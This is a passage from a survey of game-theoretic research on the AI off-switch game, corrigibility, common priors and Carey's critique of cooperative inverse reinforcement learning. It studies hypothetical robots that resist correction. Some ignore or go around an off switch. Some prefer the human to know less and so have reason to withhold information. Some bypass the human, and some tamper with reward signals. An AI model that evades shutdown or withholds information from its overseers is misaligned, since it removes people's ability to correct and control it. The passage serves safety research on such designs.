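If R can see which of the three bug levels it faces, it goes ahead when there are many bugs and otherwise asks. When asked, a novice accepts its help and an expert refuses, so R acts exactly when acting is worth more than 0, and the expected payoff is 11/6. If R can only tell "few" from "more than few", it asks only when there are few bugs. It fixes the rest without asking, because the work is worth 0.5 on average even to an expert. The expected payoff falls to 5/3, and R asks at one of the three bug levels instead of at two.

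In both examples, the better-informed players get the higher payoff. Garber and colleagues use a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya to prove that this holds for any optimal policy pair. One set of observations counts as less informative than another if we can produce it by adding noise to each player's observation separately, possibly with the help of a shared random signal. This restriction on noise is necessary. Suppose each player sees one of two random binary digits, and the action is worth 2 if they differ and −1 if they match. The best payoff is 3/4. If H instead learns only whether the digits differ, and R learns nothing, the best payoff rises to 1. Neither player sees a digit any more, but H now has a fact that neither player had before.

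There is no similar rule for whether new information makes R defer more or less. New information lets the players carry out the action in new combinations of states, and the best new combination may require R to ask more or to ask less.

### Messages before the choice

If R bypasses H because she lacks a fact, it could tell her the fact. Garber and colleagues add a round in which both players send a message at the same time, before R chooses. Sending a message does not itself lower either player's payoff. More available messages can never lower the best payoff, because the players can ignore the extra ones.

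Corollary 5.6 follows from Proposition 4.3. If R has enough messages to report everything it might observe, there is an optimal policy pair in which R always defers. If H can report everything she might observe, there is an optimal policy pair in which R never defers. In the File Deletion Game, R needs only two messages, "legacy" and "modern". H can then reply correctly in all four cases, and the payoff rises from 7/4 to 2.

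A limited vocabulary can have the opposite effect. According to Proposition 5.7, giving R one more message can make it defer less. The table below is a scaled-down version of the example behind it, with all twelve combinations equally likely:

| | R sees A₁ | R sees A₂ | R sees A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H sees B₁ | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| H sees B₂ | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| H sees B₃ | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| H sees B₄ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

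With only one possible message, R can't tell H anything about what it observed. R always defers, H allows the action only when it sees B₄, and the payoff is 2.5. With two messages, R defers and reports its observation when it sees A₁ or A₂, and acts without asking when it sees A₃. This raises the payoff to about 3.29. If R also deferred after A₃, one message would have to cover two observations. With three messages, R always defers again, and the payoff is about 3.46.

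The 1.5 in this table is a 1 in the original. With a 1, R could do just as well with two messages by always deferring and using one of them for both A₂ and A₃, so the example would not show that R must defer less. Raising the entry to 1.5 breaks the tie, and the proposition holds.

Proposition 5.8 concerns messages from H. In the example, H has four possible observations and R has five. If H can send one of two messages, the players carry out the action in every good case and no bad one, and R defers 40 per cent of the time. If she can send nothing, R defers only 20 per cent of the time. It shuts down in the other cases and gives up some small gains because it can no longer tell when they are safe. Restricting what H can tell R therefore does not reliably make R defer to her more often.

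### A human who ignores the question

H may not realize that R's choice to ask her a question is evidence about R's private information. Garber and colleagues model a human who ignores this evidence and compares u_a with u_o using only her own observation. R knows she does this and responds as well as it can.

Their examples for Propositions 4.9 and 4.11 still work with this human, because her replies are the same as before. R's unexpected behaviour in those examples therefore does not depend on signalling. But more information for H can now lower the payoff. Suppose she has three equally likely observations and R has two:

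| | R sees A | R sees B |
|---|---|---|
| H sees 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H sees 2 | 2 | −3 |
| H sees 3 | −4 | −4 |

If H can tell all three apart, she allows the action only after 1, and the best payoff is 1/3. If she cannot tell 1 from 2, she allows both, since their average is 1/4. R then asks after A and shuts down after B, and the payoff is 1/2. R would therefore prefer H to know less, which could give it a reason to keep information from her.

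*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies the same failure when asking a question carries a penalty. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf, and its sensors can tell whether the shelf bracket is sound. The action is worth 430 to the supervisor if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. The prior probability that it is broken is 0.3, so the action's expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. A supervisor who ignores what a question implies about the bracket therefore lets the robot continue. The robot expects this, so even when it senses a broken bracket, it avoids the penalty of 100 for a question that would change nothing, takes the item, and brings down the stack.

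If the supervisor knows that the robot asks only about broken brackets, she stops it when it asks. The robot is unsure how much she minds accidents, and assigns probability 0.5 to her having these payoffs. Asking is worthwhile if this probability is above 100/840, or about 0.12. The prior probability of a broken bracket does not affect the threshold, because the supervisor learns of the break from the question.

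Part of the harm arises because Tong's robot can proceed or ask but cannot shut itself down. If it could, it would rather stop than use the broken bracket, unless the other kind of supervisor valued the action at more than 840.

The problem can also disappear over repeated rounds. A toppled stack or dropped item follows 90 per cent of attempts with a broken bracket and none with a sound one, so a single accident convinces the supervisor that the bracket is broken. The robot can avoid this accident only if she acts on its question at once. If she updates her beliefs only for the next round, asking now can still prevent accidents in later rounds. Tong shows that, in that case, asking whenever the bracket is broken is better than never asking if the robot's probability that the supervisor is accident-averse exceeds 0.12/γ, where γ is the weight of the next round relative to this one.

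A human who understands R's questions is more useful but makes the game harder to solve. The File Deletion Game has 3² × 2² = 36 policy pairs, few enough to check by hand. With ten observations for each player, there are about 60 million. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They prove this by turning a known hard problem, dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, into an off-switch game. If H ignores the meaning of questions, this difficulty disappears, because an analyst can work out her replies first and then find R's best response.

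### Corrigibility without uncertainty

In an optimal policy pair, R bypasses H only when this raises the payoff it is trying to maximise for her. Garber and colleagues still see reason for concern, because a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. A designer might therefore prefer a robot that asks even when it calculates that acting without asking would give a higher payoff.

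Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds such a robot by rewarding the question itself. The robot has five utilities, with weights that decrease from the top of the list to the bottom:

1. Deferring to the human.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding irreversible effects.
5. Succeeding at the task.

The robot maximises the weighted sum of its utilities. Deferring scores 1 on the first utility, while acting and shutting down score −1. If the weights are far enough apart, no gain on the utilities lower on the list can make up for this difference. By Nayebi's Theorem 1, the best policy in a single round always defers, preserves the switch and sends only true messages. The result holds whatever each player knows, even if the human is p-rational, and it doesn't require the robot to be uncertain about the human's preferences.

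We can calculate how much this lowers the task payoff in the File Deletion Game. Task payoffs range from −5 to 5, so if we keep only the first and last utilities and give the task a weight of 1, the weight on deferring must be above 5. R then always asks, and without messages the task payoff is 1 instead of 7/4. But Nayebi's robot can send messages, and if it tells H which code it has, the task payoff is 2 and deferring doesn't lower it. An empty message also counts as truthful, so only the lowest-ranked utility gives R a reason to tell H anything useful.

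A robot that always asks can still do harm if H approves bad actions. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, but also that this robot benefits H on average if she switches it off whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and if shutdown is worth at least 0 on average. The first condition leaves much of the work of preventing harm to H, who also has to answer a question about every action.

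Nayebi extends the guarantee to several rounds, to robots that create other robots, and to utilities that a robot has learned with some error. Theorem 3 bounds the probability that the robot ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, but its assumptions are very restrictive. The smallest safety margin, which is less than the fourth weight, must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that is more than four times that weight. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9, so the robot must value the next round less than a ninth as much as the current one. Even then the bound grows quickly. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, it contains a factor of about 1.1 billion. The single-round theorem supports the design much more strongly.

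Someone could also tamper with the robot. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide for every altered agent and environment whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. An auditor can efficiently test for violations only over a limited number of steps.

### More than one robot

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extend the off-switch game to two robots. Each can take action α, take action β or ask the human to choose. The robots do not know which of several payoff tables applies. Under the Harsanyi transformation, Nature draws both the table and whether the human chooses well. The human follows a fixed p-rational rule because the researchers think a real person is unlikely to understand an AI system's model of the world well enough to reason strategically about it.

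They call the game corrigible if its only Nash equilibrium has both robots asking. In one example, two industrial robots share a payoff and should process different resources, but they do not know which robot should take which. The two possible splits are equally likely to be correct. The correct split is worth 4 and the reverse split 1. If both robots choose α they get 3, and if both choose β they get 2. If the other robot chooses α, choosing α is worth 3 and asking is worth 3.5p + 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the human is right. Asking is therefore better if p is above 2/3. The threshold is the same if the other robot chooses β or asks, so both robots ask whenever p exceeds it.

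The model also covers robots whose interests may conflict. In one of the possible payoff tables, the first robot does best if their actions differ, and the second does best if they match. For some beliefs, one robot asks more often as the human becomes less rational. This result depends on a questionable step in the model. When both robots ask a rational human, the table gives each its own best payoff, 4, but no human could give both robots that payoff, because the two payoffs add up to 5 for every actual pair of actions.

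In their other game, a robot defends a computer network against an attacker. The human knows the true payoffs and has seen the attacker's move, while the robot has only beliefs about both. Theorem 1 gives two inequalities that must hold for the robot to ask the human, one for each action it could take on its own. As in the original game, the robot gains by asking a fully rational human whenever it is uncertain which action is better, but gains nothing by asking one who replies at random.

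Uncertainty about the attacker gives the defender another reason to ask. Suppose the defender knows every payoff, but α is the better defence against one attack and β against the other. If it thinks both attacks are possible, it will still ask a rational human, because she has seen which one is under way.

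## The prior over types: where it comes from and what happens if it is wrong

In most of the games so far, R's beliefs match the prior from which Nature draws the types. A real robot gets its prior from a designer, and this can go wrong in three ways: H and R may have different priors, they may share an inaccurate one, or the prior may give probability 0 to a type that some people have. Game theorists have argued mostly about whether players share a prior, which matters the least of the three in the basic off-switch game.

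### When separate beliefs fit one lottery

Harsanyi's transformation needs a single distribution, R*, that produces every player's beliefs once she learns her own type. To see when one exists, return to the two firms that each think the other has the same costs with probability 0.8. Write LH for the case where firm 1 has low costs and firm 2 has high costs, and so on. We can rebuild R* step by step:

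1. Give LL a weight of 1.
2. A low-cost firm 1 thinks LL is four times as likely as LH, so LH gets 1/4.
3. A high-cost firm 2 thinks HH is four times as likely as LH, so HH gets 1.
4. A high-cost firm 1 thinks HH is four times as likely as HL, so HL gets 1/4.

A low-cost firm 2 thinks LL is four times as likely as HL, which agrees with these weights. Dividing the weights by their total, 2.5, gives the original probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1.

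Now suppose a low-cost firm 1 thinks its rival has low costs with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. The same steps give HL a weight of 2/3, but a low-cost firm 2's belief still requires a weight of 1/4. No R* fits all four beliefs, although each is reasonable on its own.

Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, state that if players give positive probability to every case they cannot rule out, a common prior exists exactly when every route from one case to another produces the same ratio of weights. For the two firms, this condition is one equation in four probabilities, so a small change to any one of them breaks it. The paper also proves that in a finite model, either all possible beliefs have a common prior or almost none do.

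The steps also show why there is normally only one R*, since the weight of one case determines all the others. Harsanyi proved this in the last part of his paper, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, but called R* only "essentially" unique. Suppose both firms always know whether they are competing in France or in Japan. No belief then connects the French cases with the Japanese ones, and an analyst can give France any weight. The choice doesn't affect what the firms do, because they plan separately for each country.

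Harsanyi advised analysts to use a model with a common prior unless they had special reasons not to. For cases without a common prior, he could use Selten's version of the game, which treats each type as a separate player. In an example with two firms of two possible types each, a low-cost firm 1 assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to its two possible rivals, while a low-cost firm 2 assigns 0.8 and 0.2. A Nash equilibrium requires only that each of the four resulting players does the best it can given its own probabilities, so they do not need to share a prior.

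Such an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many types and actions and players may randomise. With infinitely many types, it may not exist. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) cites a game by Friedenberg and Meier that has finitely many actions but no equilibrium on Mertens and Zamir's universal type space. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists without a common prior if the players' beliefs meet a condition called absolute continuity.

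Without a common prior, Selten's version also gives a robot designer no agreed way to average over the types, so the designer has to decide whose probabilities to use when comparing two robots.

### The dispute over common priors

Robert Aumann made the common prior central to game theory. In 1976 he proved that if people have a common prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, whatever private evidence each person has seen (summarised in Liu, 2019, *Two Tales of Epistemic Models*). In 1987 he defended the assumption of a common prior, also known as the Harsanyi doctrine, arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

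Critics have raised two objections to the common prior assumption. The first is that even when there was a real earlier stage, such as a card game before the deal, people at that stage might not have had the same beliefs. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, associate this objection with a 1995 paper by Stephen Morris. Faruk Gul's objection is more radical. He argued that with incomplete information there was no earlier stage and H's other types exist only in the analyst's notation, so we do not know what we would be accepting if we accepted a common prior. Aumann published a reply in 1998, and in 2012 Hellman and Samet described the assumption as still contested.

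Bonanno and Nehring answered Gul using his own example. One person knows whether it is raining. A second person gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5, and the first thinks these two opinions equally likely, whatever the weather. All this is common knowledge. There is no common prior, and we can expose the conflict with a ticket that pays these amounts:

| | Second person's probability of rain is 0.4 | Second person's probability of rain is 0.5 |
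|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.22 |
| No rain | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The first person knows only the row, and values the ticket at 0.11 in either row. The second knows only the column, and values it at 0.12 in either column (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.20 in one, 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.02 in the other). Each therefore knows that the other disagrees about the ticket's value.

Bonanno and Nehring proved that two people's beliefs fit a common prior, in a weak sense, exactly when the two have no commonly known disagreement of this kind. A stronger sense also requires that neither has false beliefs and that both are sure of this. The common prior assumption can therefore be stated in terms of what people believe now. This answers Gul's question about what we would be accepting, but it doesn't justify the assumption.

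Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey had started a related argument in 1982. They held that a player in a one-off game needs only an opinion about what her opponent will do. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they say she can average out all her other opinions. Harsanyi objected that this ignores useful information about the opponent, who is rational and expects her to be rational too. Liu describes the exchange as a disagreement about what both Nash equilibrium and common priors mean.

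Later work tried to reconcile the two sides. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, proposed a definition of rational play closer to ordinary decision theory. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* derives a common prior from the requirement that an outsider cannot make a guaranteed profit from the bets the players accept. In the rain example, an outsider could buy the ticket from the first person for 0.112, sell it to the second for 0.118, and keep 0.006 whether or not it rains.

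The off-switch game partly supports both Kadane and Larkey's approach and Harsanyi's. Kadane and Larkey's approach suits R because the reliabilities r⁺ and r⁻ are opinions about how H behaves. But R cannot average out U_a separately. A rational H and a random switch may both allow 70 per cent of bookings, yet R should ask only H, because only H's replies depend on the booking's value. R therefore needs a joint opinion about H's replies and the booking's value, and assuming that H is rational, as Harsanyi does, is one way to get it.

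### Why the basic game needs no agreement

Hellman and Samet provide a simple test for a finite model in which no player can rule out part of the model in a way that is common knowledge. Add up the players' types. If the total equals

(number of players − 1) × (number of cases) + 1

then every set of beliefs has a common prior. If the total is smaller, almost none do.

The booking example has three cases, three types of H and one type of R. The total number of types is 3 + 1 = 4, which matches the formula's 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. This confirms that R's own belief can always serve as the common prior. Hellman and Samet remark that games of Harsanyi's kind with more than one player and more than one case never pass the test, but this does not hold for games in which only one player has several types.

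H and R can lack a common prior without affecting play. Suppose H knows whether the booking is good, R gives this a probability of 0.4 or 0.5, and H thinks these two opinions are equally likely. This is Gul's example with a hotel in place of the rain. H still compares U_a with 0 and ignores what R believes. H and R also cannot profit by betting against each other, because they have the same payoff. Harsanyi's regress of beliefs therefore has no effect on play here, and R faces something close to a one-person decision problem.

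This changes once R has private information. In the File Deletion Game, there are four cases and two types of each player. The total number of types is 4 and the formula gives 5, so a common prior is the exception. H's reply also depends on what she believes about R's code. Suppose a designer makes R ask about all code, and let q be H's probability that the code is legacy. On version 1.0, she allows it if

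3q − 5(1 − q) > 0

that is, if q is above 5/8. The designer expects her to think the two kinds equally likely, stop the code on version 1.0, and allow it on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If she actually thinks legacy code has probability 0.8 whichever version she has, she allows everything, and the average falls to 0.5.

To predict H's reply, R now needs a belief about her belief. The convention of asking only about modern code makes H's initial opinion irrelevant, so R no longer needs a belief about it. But H then has to know R's strategy, which she did not need to know in the booking example.

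### The designer's trade-off

A prior may meet Harsanyi's consistency condition and still be wrong, as when a robot is certain that everyone loves hotels beside motorways.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the accuracy of R's beliefs from the perspective of a designer who builds R for an unknown customer. The designer knows from market research how U_a varies among customers and can make R more uncertain by exaggerating the noise in what each customer tells it.

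Average utility is highest when the standard deviation of the robot's belief equals that of the correct posterior given by Bayes' rule. The four researchers concluded that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

The message about the hotel illustrates both errors. As before, it reads "good" for 90 per cent of good hotels and 20 per cent of terrible ones:

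- If H is right 80 per cent of the time, a robot that treats the message as pure noise asks her every time and gets 2.92 instead of 3.36.
- If H is right 90 per cent of the time, R should always ask her, which is worth 3.66. A robot that thinks the message is right 95 per cent of the time follows it instead and gets 3.36.

The trade-off becomes steeper when R has more actions to choose from, because R then needs to know something about H's tastes even to decide what to propose. Suppose R can propose one of several hotels, whose values and messages are independent, to an H who never makes mistakes. A well-calibrated robot proposes a hotel with a "good" message if there is one. A robot that distrusts the messages picks at random:

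| Number of hotels | Average utility if R uses the messages | Average utility if R ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| 2 | 5.32 | 4.40 |
| 5 | 5.73 | 4.40 |

With one hotel, extra uncertainty does no harm because H corrects every mistake. With five, she can still refuse a bad proposal but cannot choose a better hotel that R failed to suggest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that designers will find it harder to preserve human oversight as robots make more complex decisions.

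Average utility counts losses from overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but H can more easily notice underconfidence. If the robot asks too often, it annoys her and she can complain to the designer. If it is overconfident, it may book the hotel before she has any reason to object. A designer who doubts the market research therefore has some reason to make R slightly too uncertain.

### A type that the robot leaves out

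A prior can also omit a type. Suppose the designer never considered that H might regret the booking, and gave R a prior over only the values 8 and 2, with probabilities 5/7 and 2/7. Nature still draws −10 with probability 3/10.

| | R's calculation | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 6.29 | 1.40 |
| Defer to a rational H | 6.29 | 4.40 |
| Defer to an H who is right 90 per cent of the time | 5.66 | 3.66 |

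If H is rational, R expects no gain from asking her, because it expects her to allow every booking. If she can make mistakes, R prefers to book without asking, even when the hotel is the terrible one, because in its model her only possible mistake is to refuse a good hotel.

R cannot correct this error by observing H. Bayes' rule multiplies a type's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that type, so a type that starts at 0 stays there. Both good types are equally likely to produce the message "bad", so any number of these messages leaves R's probabilities at 5/7 and 2/7. If R hears H refuse, it attributes the refusal to a slip. If R thinks she never slips, it considers the refusal impossible, and Bayes' rule gives no updated probabilities.

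Even a very small prior probability makes a difference. Suppose the designer gives −10 a probability of 0.001. Each independent "bad" message multiplies the odds of a terrible hotel by 0.8/0.1 = 8. Three such messages raise the probability to 0.34, and R then asks any H who is right more than 55 per cent of the time.

In the one-round game, a designer can easily cover every value of U_a by using a normal distribution as the prior, without having to imagine why H might hate the hotel. Covering every possibility is much harder when the robot learns a whole utility function. If its model of hotels has no variable for noise, it cannot assign any probability to H disliking noise, and it will misread evidence that she does.

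### Carey's faulty robots

Carey made this problem the centre of his criticism of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In his examples, H recommends an action at each step and R decides whether to follow the recommendation. H's preferences depend on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only she knows. R can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky path worth

2 − 52θ

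The risky path is therefore worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of the minus sign. This robot has the correct prior over θ, but it calculates that the risky path is worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1. Its model does not include the possibility that its reward function is faulty.

The wrong sign has the same effect as a missing type. In the faulty robot's model, no value of θ makes the safe action or shutdown the best choice, so nothing H tells it about θ can change its decision. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and these games contribute −2.5 to H's average payoff. She gets at most 2 in each of the other games, so her average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, whatever she recommends.

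Carey then added an off switch partway along the risky path and tried several ways to make it work. The published version of Carey's paper gives the payoffs:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | H's best average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| R judges for itself whether to obey the switch | Ignores the switch | Negative |
| The program forces R to obey | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The program forces R to obey, but R can go around the switch | Goes around it | Negative |
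| As above, and R gets a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
| R gets as much for shutting down as for continuing, and loses 0.01 by going around | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| As above, but R gains 0.01 by going around | Goes around it | Negative |

The forced switch works because H can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if R takes the risky path anyway. H gets a payoff of 1 from nine robots in ten and 0 from the tenth. But once R can avoid the switch, it does, because it thinks H might press the switch by mistake.

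The last two designs try to make R indifferent to shutdown, and their success depends on a difference of 0.02. Carey pointed out that R might easily gain something by bypassing the switch, for example by reusing its parts. If the designer keeps R exactly indifferent, R's choice is undefined. Letting H break the tie helps little, because R would then be indifferent everywhere and would have to leave every such decision to her.

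Nayebi proves more generally that if an environment offers both an off switch and a way to replace all future rewards with a very large constant, no agent that maximises a single reward function can meet every standard criterion for corrigibility. This applies most directly to robots that maximise a reward signal, because a robot that maximises H's actual utility would gain nothing by tampering with the signal.

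Carey's figures are deliberately severe. If only one robot in a hundred were faulty, H could recommend the safe action and get 0.99 + 0.005 × 2 − 0.005 × 50 = 0.75 on average, even without a switch. But the faulty robot, which is the one an off switch is meant to stop, would still ignore her.

The deference theorems do not cover these cases because they assume that R has the correct posterior. According to Carey, an error in the prior can cause the same trouble as an error in the reward function. A designer who wanted to rule out both errors would need a robot that is uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so the designer would have to use approximations, which can introduce new errors.

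Milli and her co-authors proposed a safeguard against wrong models. R follows H's orders for an initial period and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions fail, R keeps obeying her from then on. Carey replied with a counterexample in which R cannot tell two actions apart. H always orders the better one, but R records both under the same name, so its predictions appear perfect. After the initial period, R performs the worse action every time, so if the better action is shutting down, R never shuts down.

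### Replies to Carey

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a disagreement between Carey and Milli et al. about whether a robot's willingness to overrule people is a benefit or a flaw. Milli et al. have in mind a robot with a good model, and Carey has in mind one with a bad model. Both are right about their own case, but the robot cannot tell from its model alone which case it is in.

Gleave replied that any method fails if someone implements it wrongly, but this doesn't settle how much must be right for a method to work. In his comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, he placed the two approaches at opposite extremes, with one maximising human reward and the other trying to avoid doing the wrong thing even when the model is mistaken. He thought practical systems would need some of both, and that nobody yet had a good theory for combining them.

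Freedman and Gleave also suggested that corrigibility might fail gracefully. When the robots in their examples stopped being strictly corrigible, they usually waited for more information or became cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the plan H had just rejected. Carey's faulty robot, by contrast, has no uncertainty that would make it pause, so it keeps doing what H has told it to stop doing.

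*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a robot of this kind responds properly to shutdown requests. The robot must be able to infer a hidden variable in the model with certainty, control whether it shuts down, and know what the human has observed. The human must also never request shutdown when continuing would be better. The proof shows that if such a robot is certain an attentive human would ask it to stop, it will calculate that stopping is best. This result doesn't hold for Carey's faulty robot, because it misjudges the value of stopping even when it knows θ.

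Carey also wanted his small, verified shutdown module to be able to override R's actions, and wanted R to have no incentive to damage or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it. These properties should hold even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. Verifying the module's code would ensure only that it can override R. R's incentives would still depend on its beliefs and rewards, as the examples of robots that go around the switch show. Carey thought a system meeting all these requirements was feasible within the cooperative framework, but he did not build one.
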